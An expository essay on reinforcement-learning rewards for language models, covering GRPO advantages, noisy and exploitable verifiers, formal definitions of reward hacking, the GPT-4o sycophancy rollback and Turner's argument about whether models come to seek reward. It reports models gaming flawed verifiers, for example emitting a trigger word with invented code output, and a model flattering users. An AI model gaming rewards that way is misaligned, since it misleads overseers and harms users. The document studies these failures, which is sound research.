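# Whether Training Rewards Must Track Output Quality or Only Improve Later Behaviour

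## What a training reward does, and two standards for judging it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers use this method on language models that have already learned to predict text, to make their answers more useful to people or more often correct in mathematics and programming. The reward usually depends on a judgement of the answer, such as a person preferring it to another answer or a program finding that it matches the answer key. One natural standard for a reward is therefore whether it accurately measures the answer's quality. Another is whether the system behaves better after training on it. These standards can conflict, because accurate rewards sometimes hinder learning and undeserved ones sometimes help it.

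### From an answer to an update

A language model might be asked, "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The standard method is to factorise 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, add one to each exponent and multiply the results to get 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The model has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to the prompt. It draws each response from that distribution, so its answer can vary. Training changes the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities.

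The reward for a response can come from a verifier, which is a program or model that checks the output. For a maths question, the verifier extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with an answer key (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*). Here 24 earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Where no key exists, developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. They fit a reward model to many such pairs so that it tends to score the preferred response higher, then use it to score new responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs that it puts in the same order as their true quality, regardless of the size of the gap between the two scores.

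Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce training with right-or-wrong rewards to a short loop. Pick a question, sample several answers from the current model, give each answer a weight that depends on how the answers scored, and change the parameters by the rule

θ ← θ + η · (1/M) · Σ Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

In this rule, x is the question, y₁ to y_M are the sampled answers, Zᵢ is the weight on answer i (which practitioners call the advantage), θ denotes the parameters and η is a small step size. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make answer yᵢ more probable. A positive weight moves them in that direction, a negative weight moves them in the opposite direction, and the size of the weight sets how far they move. This is a policy-gradient update, and it is much like ordinary training on worked examples,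 except that the model has produced the examples itself. Each answer has a single weight, so its correct steps get the same weight as a mistake at the end.

The simplest choice of weight is the reward itself. Most methods first subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the policy's average reward on that question, so that answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less probable. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the particular answer does not change the expected update and only reduces how much the update varies between samples. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) relies on this standard result.

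A now common way of getting the baseline, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer is compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a simple example. Four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and are reinforced, while the wrong ones get −1 and are suppressed. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even when all four are excellent. In *DeepSeekMath*, a model with 7 billion parameters went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training with this method.

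Davis and Recht show that when a faultless verifier marks each answer right or wrong, using the reward itself as the weight amounts to gradient ascent on the probability of a correct answer. A reward that accurately judges the present answers therefore also improves later ones, at least on average, but the question is harder when rewards are graded.

### Four poor answers, accurately scored

Suppose a grader marks the working on the divisor question from 0 to 1, and the model produces four wrong answers. The marks below are invented, but assume each is exactly what the answer deserves.

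| Answer | Mark | Group-relative advantage | Mark minus a pass mark of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, a guess | 0.1 | −1.34 | −0.4 |
| 8, from listing divisors and stopping early | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.3 |
| 6, from factorising correctly and adding the exponents | 0.3 | +0.45 | −0.2 |
| 9, from factorising correctly, adding one to each exponent, then adding where it should multiply | 0.4 | +1.34 | −0.1 |

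The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.112, using the population formula. *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, states the same formula for its own group advantages. (Dividing by three instead of four under the square root gives advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39, which doesn't change the signs.) Two of the wrong answers have positive advantages, so the update makes them more probable even though every mark is correct. Marks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would have produced identical advantages, because the formula measures each mark only relative to the rest of its group.

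*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), on a document-reading model, argues that because the model's rewards are verifiable, "the advantage reflects genuine task quality". In the divisor case, the marks do reflect quality, but the advantages reflect it only relative to the model's other attempts at the same question. An answer worth 0.4 gets an advantage of +1.34 in one group, while an answer worth 0.6 gets −1.34 in the other.

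The quality standard is the view that a reward is correct only if it tracks how good the rewarded output is. The four answers contain at least three versions of this standard, which differ in strength and have quite different requirements.

Under the absolute standard, only good outputs may get a positive signal. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adopts this standard for tasks where correctness is objective but graded scores are poorly calibrated, on the principle that a failed answer should never receive a positive advantage. Its baseline is the group mean or the pass mark for correctness, whichever is higher. With a pass mark of 0.5, all four divisor answers get a negative weight, as the last column of the table shows, and the probability they lose goes to answers outside the group, whatever those are. Rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers, also meets the absolute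 standard, and it would make no update on this group.

Garg and colleagues tested their baseline on models that learn to rate pairs of candidate solutions. Models trained with it on coding did better on mathematics than GRPO-trained ones, and models trained with it on mathematics did better on coding. This supports the absolute version, in which failed answers get no positive signal, but the evidence is that models trained this way behave better later.

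There is also reason to doubt that the sign of a single advantage means much. A constant baseline of 0 gives all four poor answers positive weights and a constant baseline of 1 gives them all negative weights, yet the expected update is the same. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* ran roughly this comparison with right-or-wrong rewards on science questions. One variant only pushed correct answers up and the other only pushed wrong answers down. Both performed about as well as standard GRPO, with 8 training examples and with 1,024. The paper notes that Zhu and colleagues found the negative-only variant superior in mathematics, so the matter is not settled. Garg and colleagues would answer that training uses small samples, not expectations. A group typically has 4 to 16 attempts, and its mean falls below the policy's true average about half the time. In those groups, mediocre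 answers get a higher advantage than they would if measured against the true average.

The ordinal version requires only that better outputs get higher rewards than worse ones. The divisor group satisfies it, since 9 gets more than 6 and 6 gets more than 8. Accuracy on preference pairs measures this, and it is probably what most people mean when they call a reward model good. The ordinal version does not specify whose outputs the reward has to rank. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) applies a demanding standard, measuring its reward during training on the policy's own changing answers, 25,600 of them in each run, against an answer key that the reward had no access to. The choice of outputs matters because, according to Razin and colleagues, a reward model can rank the answers in a public benchmark well and those of the policy in training badly.

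The weakest version allows individual rewards to be wrong as long as the signal is right on average. Suppose that a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7 but still favours correct answers, and Gupta and Joshi show that this remains true as long as the two error rates add up to less than one. Such a verifier will sometimes reward a wrong answer and punish a right one in the same group, which violates both of the stricter versions.

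*PearlVLA* calls the group-normalised signal biased because it is no longer an unbiased estimate of how to raise the expected reward. Davis and Recht find that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the signal is close to an unbiased estimate of how to raise a different quantity, 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. That quantity rises whenever p does, so the aim on a single question is unchanged. Over many questions, the method puts relatively more weight on those the model nearly always fails or nearly always gets right than maximising expected reward would.

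### Judging a reward by what follows

The rival view, the effect standard, holds that a reward is justified if training on it makes later behaviour better, whatever the rewarded output was worth. It has had a formal statement for well over a decade. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, observe that a reward ordinarily plays two roles at once. It evaluates behaviour on the designer's behalf, and it guides the learner. They allow the two to differ. The designer keeps an objective reward for evaluation and may pick any other reward R for guidance, and the best R is the one that maximises

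E[U_O(h)], with h drawn from the histories that learner A, guided by R, produces in environment M

where U_O(h) is the average objective reward over the history h. Nothing in this formula compares R with the objective output by output. A shaping reward, an extra reward for steps toward a goal, is a special case.

Bratman and colleagues also report two results that show when the standards can conflict. First, if the candidates include the designer's own objective, the best R can never do worse than that objective, because the designer could always choose it. Second, a learner with no limits gains nothing from any other choice. Departing from the true objective helps only when the learner plans too shallowly, computes too little or has a wrong picture of its surroundings. Sorg, Singh and Lewis had already argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-chosen internal rewards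 can make up for such limits. Language models trained on a few sampled answers per question are limited learners, so the second result does not rule out a benefit for them.

The effect standard is a comparison, usually of whether a learner becomes better under one reward than it would have under another. Most of the terms of that comparison need to be specified, including the other reward and the learner, so nobody can grade a reward on this standard by looking at the reward alone. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with several public reward models, the reward model that did best changed from one language model to another.

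The later behaviour must be judged by something other than the reward under test. Otherwise, reward hacking (earning high reward in a way that does not serve what the designer wanted) would count as success. The standard should be the designer's objective, but experiments often use a stand-in. Razin and colleagues use a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preference, so an improvement in their results means a higher score from ArmoRM.

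Whether a reward is justified can depend on when training stops. When Razin and colleagues trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters, a perfectly accurate reward model raised true quality more slowly than less accurate ones, none of which ordered more than 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. The accurate model's scores lay close together, which made the updates small. Over the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even beat training on the true reward. With longer training the order can reverse, because quality under the imperfect reward levels off sooner and may then fall.

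Finally, the judgment depends on which situations count. Garg and colleagues base their case on tasks outside the training domain, and they acknowledge that their method may do worse than GRPO on the tasks it was trained on. Someone who cared only about the training tasks could take the same results as favouring GRPO.

Both standards require judgements of quality. The effect standard applies them to the model's later behaviour, and the quality standard applies them to the output that earned the reward.

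### Where the two standards part

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a small example in which accurate rewards slow learning. A simulated policy chooses among answers to one prompt. The best is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the mediocre answer starts out more probable than the best. Training reinforces each answer in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so a common, fairly good answer can gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one. Under accurate rewards, the policy comes to favour the mediocre answer, and as the average reward nears 0.8, the updates become tiny and progress stalls. When the researchers gave the mediocre answer a false reward of −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. They prove that making the best answer rarer at the start can make the delay under accurate rewards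 arbitrarily long. The proof assumes a very simple policy and exact gradients, which no language model has. Still, the answer 9 plausibly corresponds to the mediocre answer, and 24 to the rare best one.

The table sets this pair beside two results that Gupta and Joshi collect from other studies.

| | Later behaviour better | Later behaviour worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate reward** | Rewards from the true answers raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, by 29.1 points on the MATH-500 test | A correct 0.8 for a mediocre answer stalls the policy, in the simulation by Shang and colleagues |
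| **Inaccurate reward** | A false −1 for that same answer lets the policy reach the best one sooner | A checker that wrongly rewards the word "python" leaves a model 0.6% right on arithmetic tasks, against 85.6% with a clean checker |

Where a real case belongs in the table sometimes depends on how quality is defined. Shang and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to obey two instructions at once, such as beginning the response with a verb. One reward gave half a mark for each instruction obeyed, and the other gave a full mark for obeying both and nothing otherwise. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the model could end up learning only the easy one under half marks, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. If quality is the share of instructions obeyed, half marks are accurate and this result belongs at the top right of the table. Shang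 and colleagues count only full compliance as success, so by their standard half marks are inaccurate and the same training run belongs at the bottom right. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some cases where one was much easier, the model learned both instructions quickly under half marks and failed under the stricter reward.

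## The case for rewards that track output quality

The argument for requiring rewards to track output quality is that training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever the reason for their scores. If scores differ systematically from quality, a capable learner will eventually produce poor outputs that score well. Further training then makes those outputs more common, so a reward that departs from quality eventually makes behaviour worse, even if it helps for a while.

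The claim about training follows almost directly from the update rule, which uses an answer's reward and not its true quality. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. But training can only amplify answers the model already produces sometimes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that, in their mathematical model of GRPO, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. They present this as a limit on what a model can learn to do well, but it also limits what a model can learn to exploit.

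### When a proxy is hackable

It is harder to say whether a learner will find the gaps between score and quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave reward hacking its first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward that the designer uses in training. Write V(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

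V_proxy(π′) > V_proxy(π) and V_true(π′) < V_true(π)

Switching from π to π′ would then raise the score and make behaviour worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 per clean room. One proxy counts only the attic, and another counts the attic and the bedroom. The last row of the table is an addition to their example.

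| What the robot cleans | True reward | Attic-only proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All three on 90% of days, otherwise nothing | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. The other proxy omits the kitchen but never reverses the owner's ranking of any two sets of rooms, so it is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. If the robot may act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning all three rooms on 90% of days is worth more to the owner than cleaning only the attic and bedroom every day (2.7 against 2), but it scores lower on the proxy (1.8 against 2).

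Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant. A language model can choose its outputs at random, so almost any inaccurate reward for it is hackable by their definition.

This doesn't establish that training on such a reward will go wrong, because the definition requires only that a harmful switch exists, whether or not training would make it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that training led to hacking in five.

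### Random verifier errors

A verifier that makes mistakes at random can pass even this severe test. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier by two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Subtracting both from 1 gives J, which statisticians know as Youden's index. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3,

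J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6

J is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones, here 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A policy that answers correctly with probability c has an average reward of 0.1 + 0.6c, so a more accurate policy always has a higher average reward. At J = 0 every policy has the same average reward, and below zero the order reverses. This assumes that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the answer is right.

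If the policy is right half the time, its average reward is 0.4. Right answers average 0.3 above that and wrong ones 0.3 below, compared with 0.5 above and below the average under a faultless verifier. After dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.49, the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 1.22, compared with 2 under the faultless verifier. The model still learns in the right direction, but at roughly 60% of the speed.

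Rad and colleagues put this in an equation for w, the probability of a wrong answer to a given question:

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and η is the step size. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers disappear or become dominant. When J is positive, noise changes how long learning takes but not its final result, given unlimited training. Rad and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming problems with artificial noise, and found the predicted switch from learning to unlearning at J = 0.

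Two verifiers with the same J can produce different training results. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The equation suggests why. If a model is wrong 90% of the time and the verifier errs only by rejecting right answers, rewards are rare, σ is about 0.17 and each reward has a large effect. If the verifier instead errs only by accepting wrong answers, σ is about 0.44 and learning is 2.6 times slower.

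Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested how much reward noise a language model can be trained with. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards on randomly chosen questions, giving every wrong answer 1 and every right answer 0. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. The update on a reversed question points entirely the wrong way, so the 40% result depends on what the model learns from the other 60% of questions generalising.

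Lv and colleagues suggest that the loss is small because wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. For open-ended tasks, they count a response as good if rewarding it eventually improves test performance. This definition may suit engineers, but it avoids the disagreement by ruling out any conflict between the quality standard and the effect standard. Under it, a poor answer could never earn a useful reward.

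Tolerance of random errors also has limits. When Lv and colleagues ran the same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with rewards reversed on 30% of questions, its MATH-500 accuracy fell to 0, although J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. They attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning before training. It may have had too little skill to generalise from the other 70%. Noise can also lower final accuracy in other settings. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained OLMo3-7B on arithmetic with a verifier that randomly rejected half of all correct answers, and the model finished at 80.0%, compared with 93.5% under an error-free verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, found that random errors lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their training had a fixed length and penalised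 the model for drifting from its starting point, so more time would not necessarily have closed the gap.

Researchers disagree about which random errors are worst. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards for whole questions because they expected that reversing them for individual answers would have little effect. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found nearly the opposite. Reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, but reversing 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Group-relative advantages could account for this. When a model gives eight wrong answers to a hard question, marking all eight as right still gives them equal rewards, so their advantages stay at zero, but marking just one as right gives that answer an advantage of +2.65.

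Nearly all this evidence comes from Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, 44 of which use a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve on maths tests even with random rewards, but *Spurious Rewards* reports that such gains often don't appear in Llama3 or OLMo2. The 72.02% figure is therefore good evidence that a capable model can learn despite heavy noise, but poor evidence that models in general can.

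### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers rarely err at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers tend to reject right answers in an unexpected format, while language models acting as judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Gupta and Joshi give that paper's figures for MATH-500. The rule checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, for a J of about 0.90. The judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, for a J of about 0.50. If J were all that mattered, both would be usable, and training with the judge would only be slower.

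Egashira and colleagues tested this assumption on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one flaw to a faultless verifier, so that any response containing the word "python" also earned the full reward. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% of these problems before training, 85.6% after training with the faultless verifier, and 0.6% after training with the flawed one. Even with sixteen attempts at each question, the model trained with the flawed verifier found the right answer to only 4.0% of them, compared with 86.2% for the untrained model.

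When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write a few lines of Python code, which it could not run, and make up the output, rather than just add the word to otherwise good answers. For the sum above it gave −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with that word, went on to mostly sound arithmetic and finished at 64.3%. With both flaws, learning stops once every answer in a group gets a reward of 1, because all the advantages are then zero. By that point the "python" model had lost its ability to do the arithmetic, while the "Certainly" model had only stopped improving.

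To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a phrase's conditional advantage as the average advantage that sampled outputs containing the phrase would have under a perfect verifier. A positive value means outputs with the phrase are better than usual. They then did about 60 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The table shows four of these runs.

| Phrase that earned the reward | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
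|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A flawed reward does the most damage when the behaviour it wrongly rewards is both easy for the model to produce and bad for the task. The model trained on "reason step by", a common phrase that tends to appear in poor answers, ended up repeating its own instructions, which contain those words, and never gave an answer. A rarer phrase with almost the same conditional advantage did no visible harm, because correct answers outcompeted it before it could spread. The two phrases that tend to appear in good answers spread and then kept the model from improving further.

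A verifier's overall error rate is a poor guide to the results of training on it. One flawed verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, and training on it reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay on only one side of the correct answer. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes before training but gave worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B, apparently because it pushed the model to estimate consistently too high or too low. By contrast, a verifier that rejected every answer in English began with a false-negative rate close to 1, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. Egashira and colleagues score only the number at the end of a response, so this counts as only a delay, though a user who wanted an answer in English might consider it a failure.

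Whether a model finds a flaw in the verifier also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during the experiment and learned as if the verifier were faultless. When the word earned the false reward only half the time, the base models also stopped exploiting it. At 80%, the Qwen run began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100. A wrong answer containing the word earned 0.8 on average at that rate, while a right one still earned 1, so the model could still raise its reward by answering correctly.

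These flaws were artificial, but some natural verifiers have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Zhao and colleagues used a judge that could be fooled by phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94.26% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". When Li, Wu and Liu used another judge, five of ten runs collapsed on maths problems, mostly into giving empty answers. Leaky unit tests, which pass some incorrect programs, have proved less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that close to half of the undeserved reward from such tests went to programs with real bugs, but in three model families the share of false positives did not grow with training, and accuracy on held-out problems was unaffected. Apparently those models had no simple, repeatable way to write incorrect programs that passed the tests.

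The argument for rewarding quality is most convincing over time, because a model trained with a reward that ignores correctness can improve at first and then get worse. Lv and colleagues also tried such a reward. It gave 0.025 for each of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that", with a penalty for repetition. Qwen-2.5-7B reached a peak of 70.21% on MATH-500, almost as good as with correct rewards, and then declined. It had begun to reconsider its reasoning repeatedly, often after finding the right answer, until it ran out of space before it could state one.

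### User ratings and GPT-4o

The best-documented case in a deployed product involved a reward that came from users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

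A thumbs-up may accurately record whether a user liked a response, but it is an inaccurate measure of what OpenAI wanted. A model can exploit this error because agreeing with people is consistent, easy to learn and often popular. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

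OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and got good results on their ratings, their preferences between responses and their patterns of use. Those measures have the same weakness as the reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were good, which it calls the wrong decision.

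The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and has not published a comparison between models trained with and without the rating signal, so the ratings are only a plausible contributor.

### How accurate a reward has to be

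These results count against the two stricter versions of the quality standard, the absolute and the ordinal. Randomly reversed rewards violate both, yet Qwen-2.5-7B learned from them almost as well as from correct ones. In the simulation by Shang and colleagues, giving a mediocre answer a false −1 violated the ordinal version but made learning faster.

The weakest version requires only that the signal be right on average, which is not enough. The "python" verifier met this requirement. It gave every right answer a reward of 1 and gave a wrong answer 1 only if it contained the word "python", so J was positive at the start and stayed positive until nearly every wrong answer contained the word. An average over the model's current answers doesn't show how training will change them, and training shifts them toward the errors that are rewarded.

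The evidence supports a requirement between tracking output quality and only improving later behaviour. A reward should not reliably favour any kind of poor output that the learner produces often enough for training to reinforce. Other reward errors slow training and sometimes reduce accuracy, so developers still have reason to reduce them, but they do not usually make training counterproductive. Llama-3.1-8B is the main exception, which suggests that the requirement is sufficient only for learners that already have some competence.

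A defender of the stricter versions can reply that nobody knows in advance which errors in a reward a model will find. A verifier that was harmless for one Qwen model ruined another. A stronger model may also be better at getting mistakes past a verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier working without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. On this view, the reward should be as accurate as possible.

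That is a reasonable precaution, but general accuracy is a weak safeguard. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors than the two-sided one but trained worse models, and Gupta and Joshi report that a checker far more accurate than a standard one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Looking for the specific errors a model can exploit appears to be more effective. Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that fooled their judge and retrained it to reject them, which prevented all eight collapses they had seen. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

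Egashira and colleagues found that alternating a flawed verifier with a faultless one can also help. When they used the faultless verifier on one step in ten, most runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then gave every answer the same reward and had no effect on training, so the model learned only from the steps that used the faultless verifier.

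## Reward as reinforcement and reward as evidence

Asking how accurate a reward has to be assumes that a reward is a kind of measurement. Much of reinforcement learning theory encourages this assumption by treating the reward as the designer's goal in numerical form. The reward hypothesis is the general claim that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

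Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejects this way of thinking about rewards in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He regards a reward as a tool for changing a learner and argues that developers should choose it for the behaviour it produces. His conclusion is close to the effect standard, but he bases it on how training works rather than on cases in which inaccurate rewards happen to help.

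### Turner's argument

In the update rule, a reward affects the model only through the weight Zᵢ, which multiplies the gradient for answer i. Doubling that weight has the same effect as doubling the step size for that answer. The rule doesn't depend on what the designer meant the reward to measure, and the model usually doesn't receive the reward as an input.

The learner therefore need not represent the reward or want it. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the button is pressed, the robot's network is processing information about the rubbish, the bin and the movements of its own arm, so the update strengthens the computations that lead from seeing rubbish to picking it up. The button plays no part in those computations. If the training took place in a blue room, nobody would expect the robot to pursue blue walls, and Turner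 sees no better reason to expect it to pursue button presses. He calls a system a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers the reward without the task to the task without the reward.

An obvious objection is that training selects systems that earn high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for whatever coincides with reward. If a robot earns reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours earning reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim for it.

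Because a reward alters a network, Turner concludes that, unlike a utility function, it "does not express relative goodness" of outcomes. He therefore argues that developers should use reward as a reinforcement schedule, designed to strengthen the right computations.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, an essay from the same year, Turner illustrates this with a dog. A trainer who wants the dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat when its front paws have just left the ground. Slightly raised paws aren't the trainer's goal, but the treat makes the dog more likely to raise them again, and the trainer can build on that. Turner compares a loss function, the number that training tries to reduce, to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

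### Whether learners come to want reward

Describing reward as a multiplier is accurate for policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, and in 2023 Turner added a note restricting his essay to such methods. Even for these methods, the description covers only one update at a time. Averaged over many samples, the weighted gradients point in the direction that raises expected reward, which is why designers use them.

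Turner's claim that a learner need not want reward is hard to dispute. A model could learn to count divisors without any notion of being graded. His stronger claim, that learners will not come to value reward above other things, is more controversial.

Some agents choose actions by looking ahead to predicted rewards. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches for moves likely to end in a win, which is what its reward records. Turner replies that the search relies on a learned evaluator of positions, which is shaped by past rewards but is not itself the reward. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, writes that in general training makes the learned evaluator approximate the reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations. Such a planner pursues an estimate of reward, which in familiar situations may amount to much the same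 thing as pursuing reward. AlphaZero is an especially weak case for Turner because, with enough search, it reaches the ends of games, where the actual result replaces the estimate.

Policy-gradient training can also produce a learner that tracks reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes now and then. A network with no input and no memory learns to pull the lever that has been rewarded, and after a change it keeps pulling that lever until further training reverses the habit. A network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch after a few failures, so it can adapt to a change even with its parameters frozen. This network uses past rewards as evidence about which lever to pull, even though the training algorithm used them only as multipliers on the parameter updates.

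Language models raise a different problem for Turner, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 he wrote that he had not yet analysed such systems. He has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that a learner must acquire other goals first because it doesn't yet know about reward. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. Some models write in their reasoning that they want a high reward. Turner considers such remarks ambiguous, since a model might use "reward" as shorthand for doing well, repeat its training text about AI systems, or want reward only as a means to something else.

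Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human preferences, made the strongest challenge in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands its situation well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to do the task, so training should select for it. This depends on how often reward and task success differ during training, because if they never differ, both policies score the same and training favours neither. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that with human raters there are always small differences, so a model could almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

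Byrnes replied that training doesn't always produce the highest-scoring policy. A learner that comes to want the task early on may avoid experiences that would change its mind, and regularisation, which penalises some policies for reasons unrelated to reward, can favour one that scores a little lower. In Turner's example of such avoidance, an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries can now earn 100 for a blueberry at the end of a maze. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it may stay away in order to keep getting raspberries. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to foresee this change could also foresee the reward, and would go and get the blueberry. The predictions differ because Turner's assumes that the agent plans with a fixed preference for raspberries, while Cannell's assumes that it plans with a running estimate of reward.

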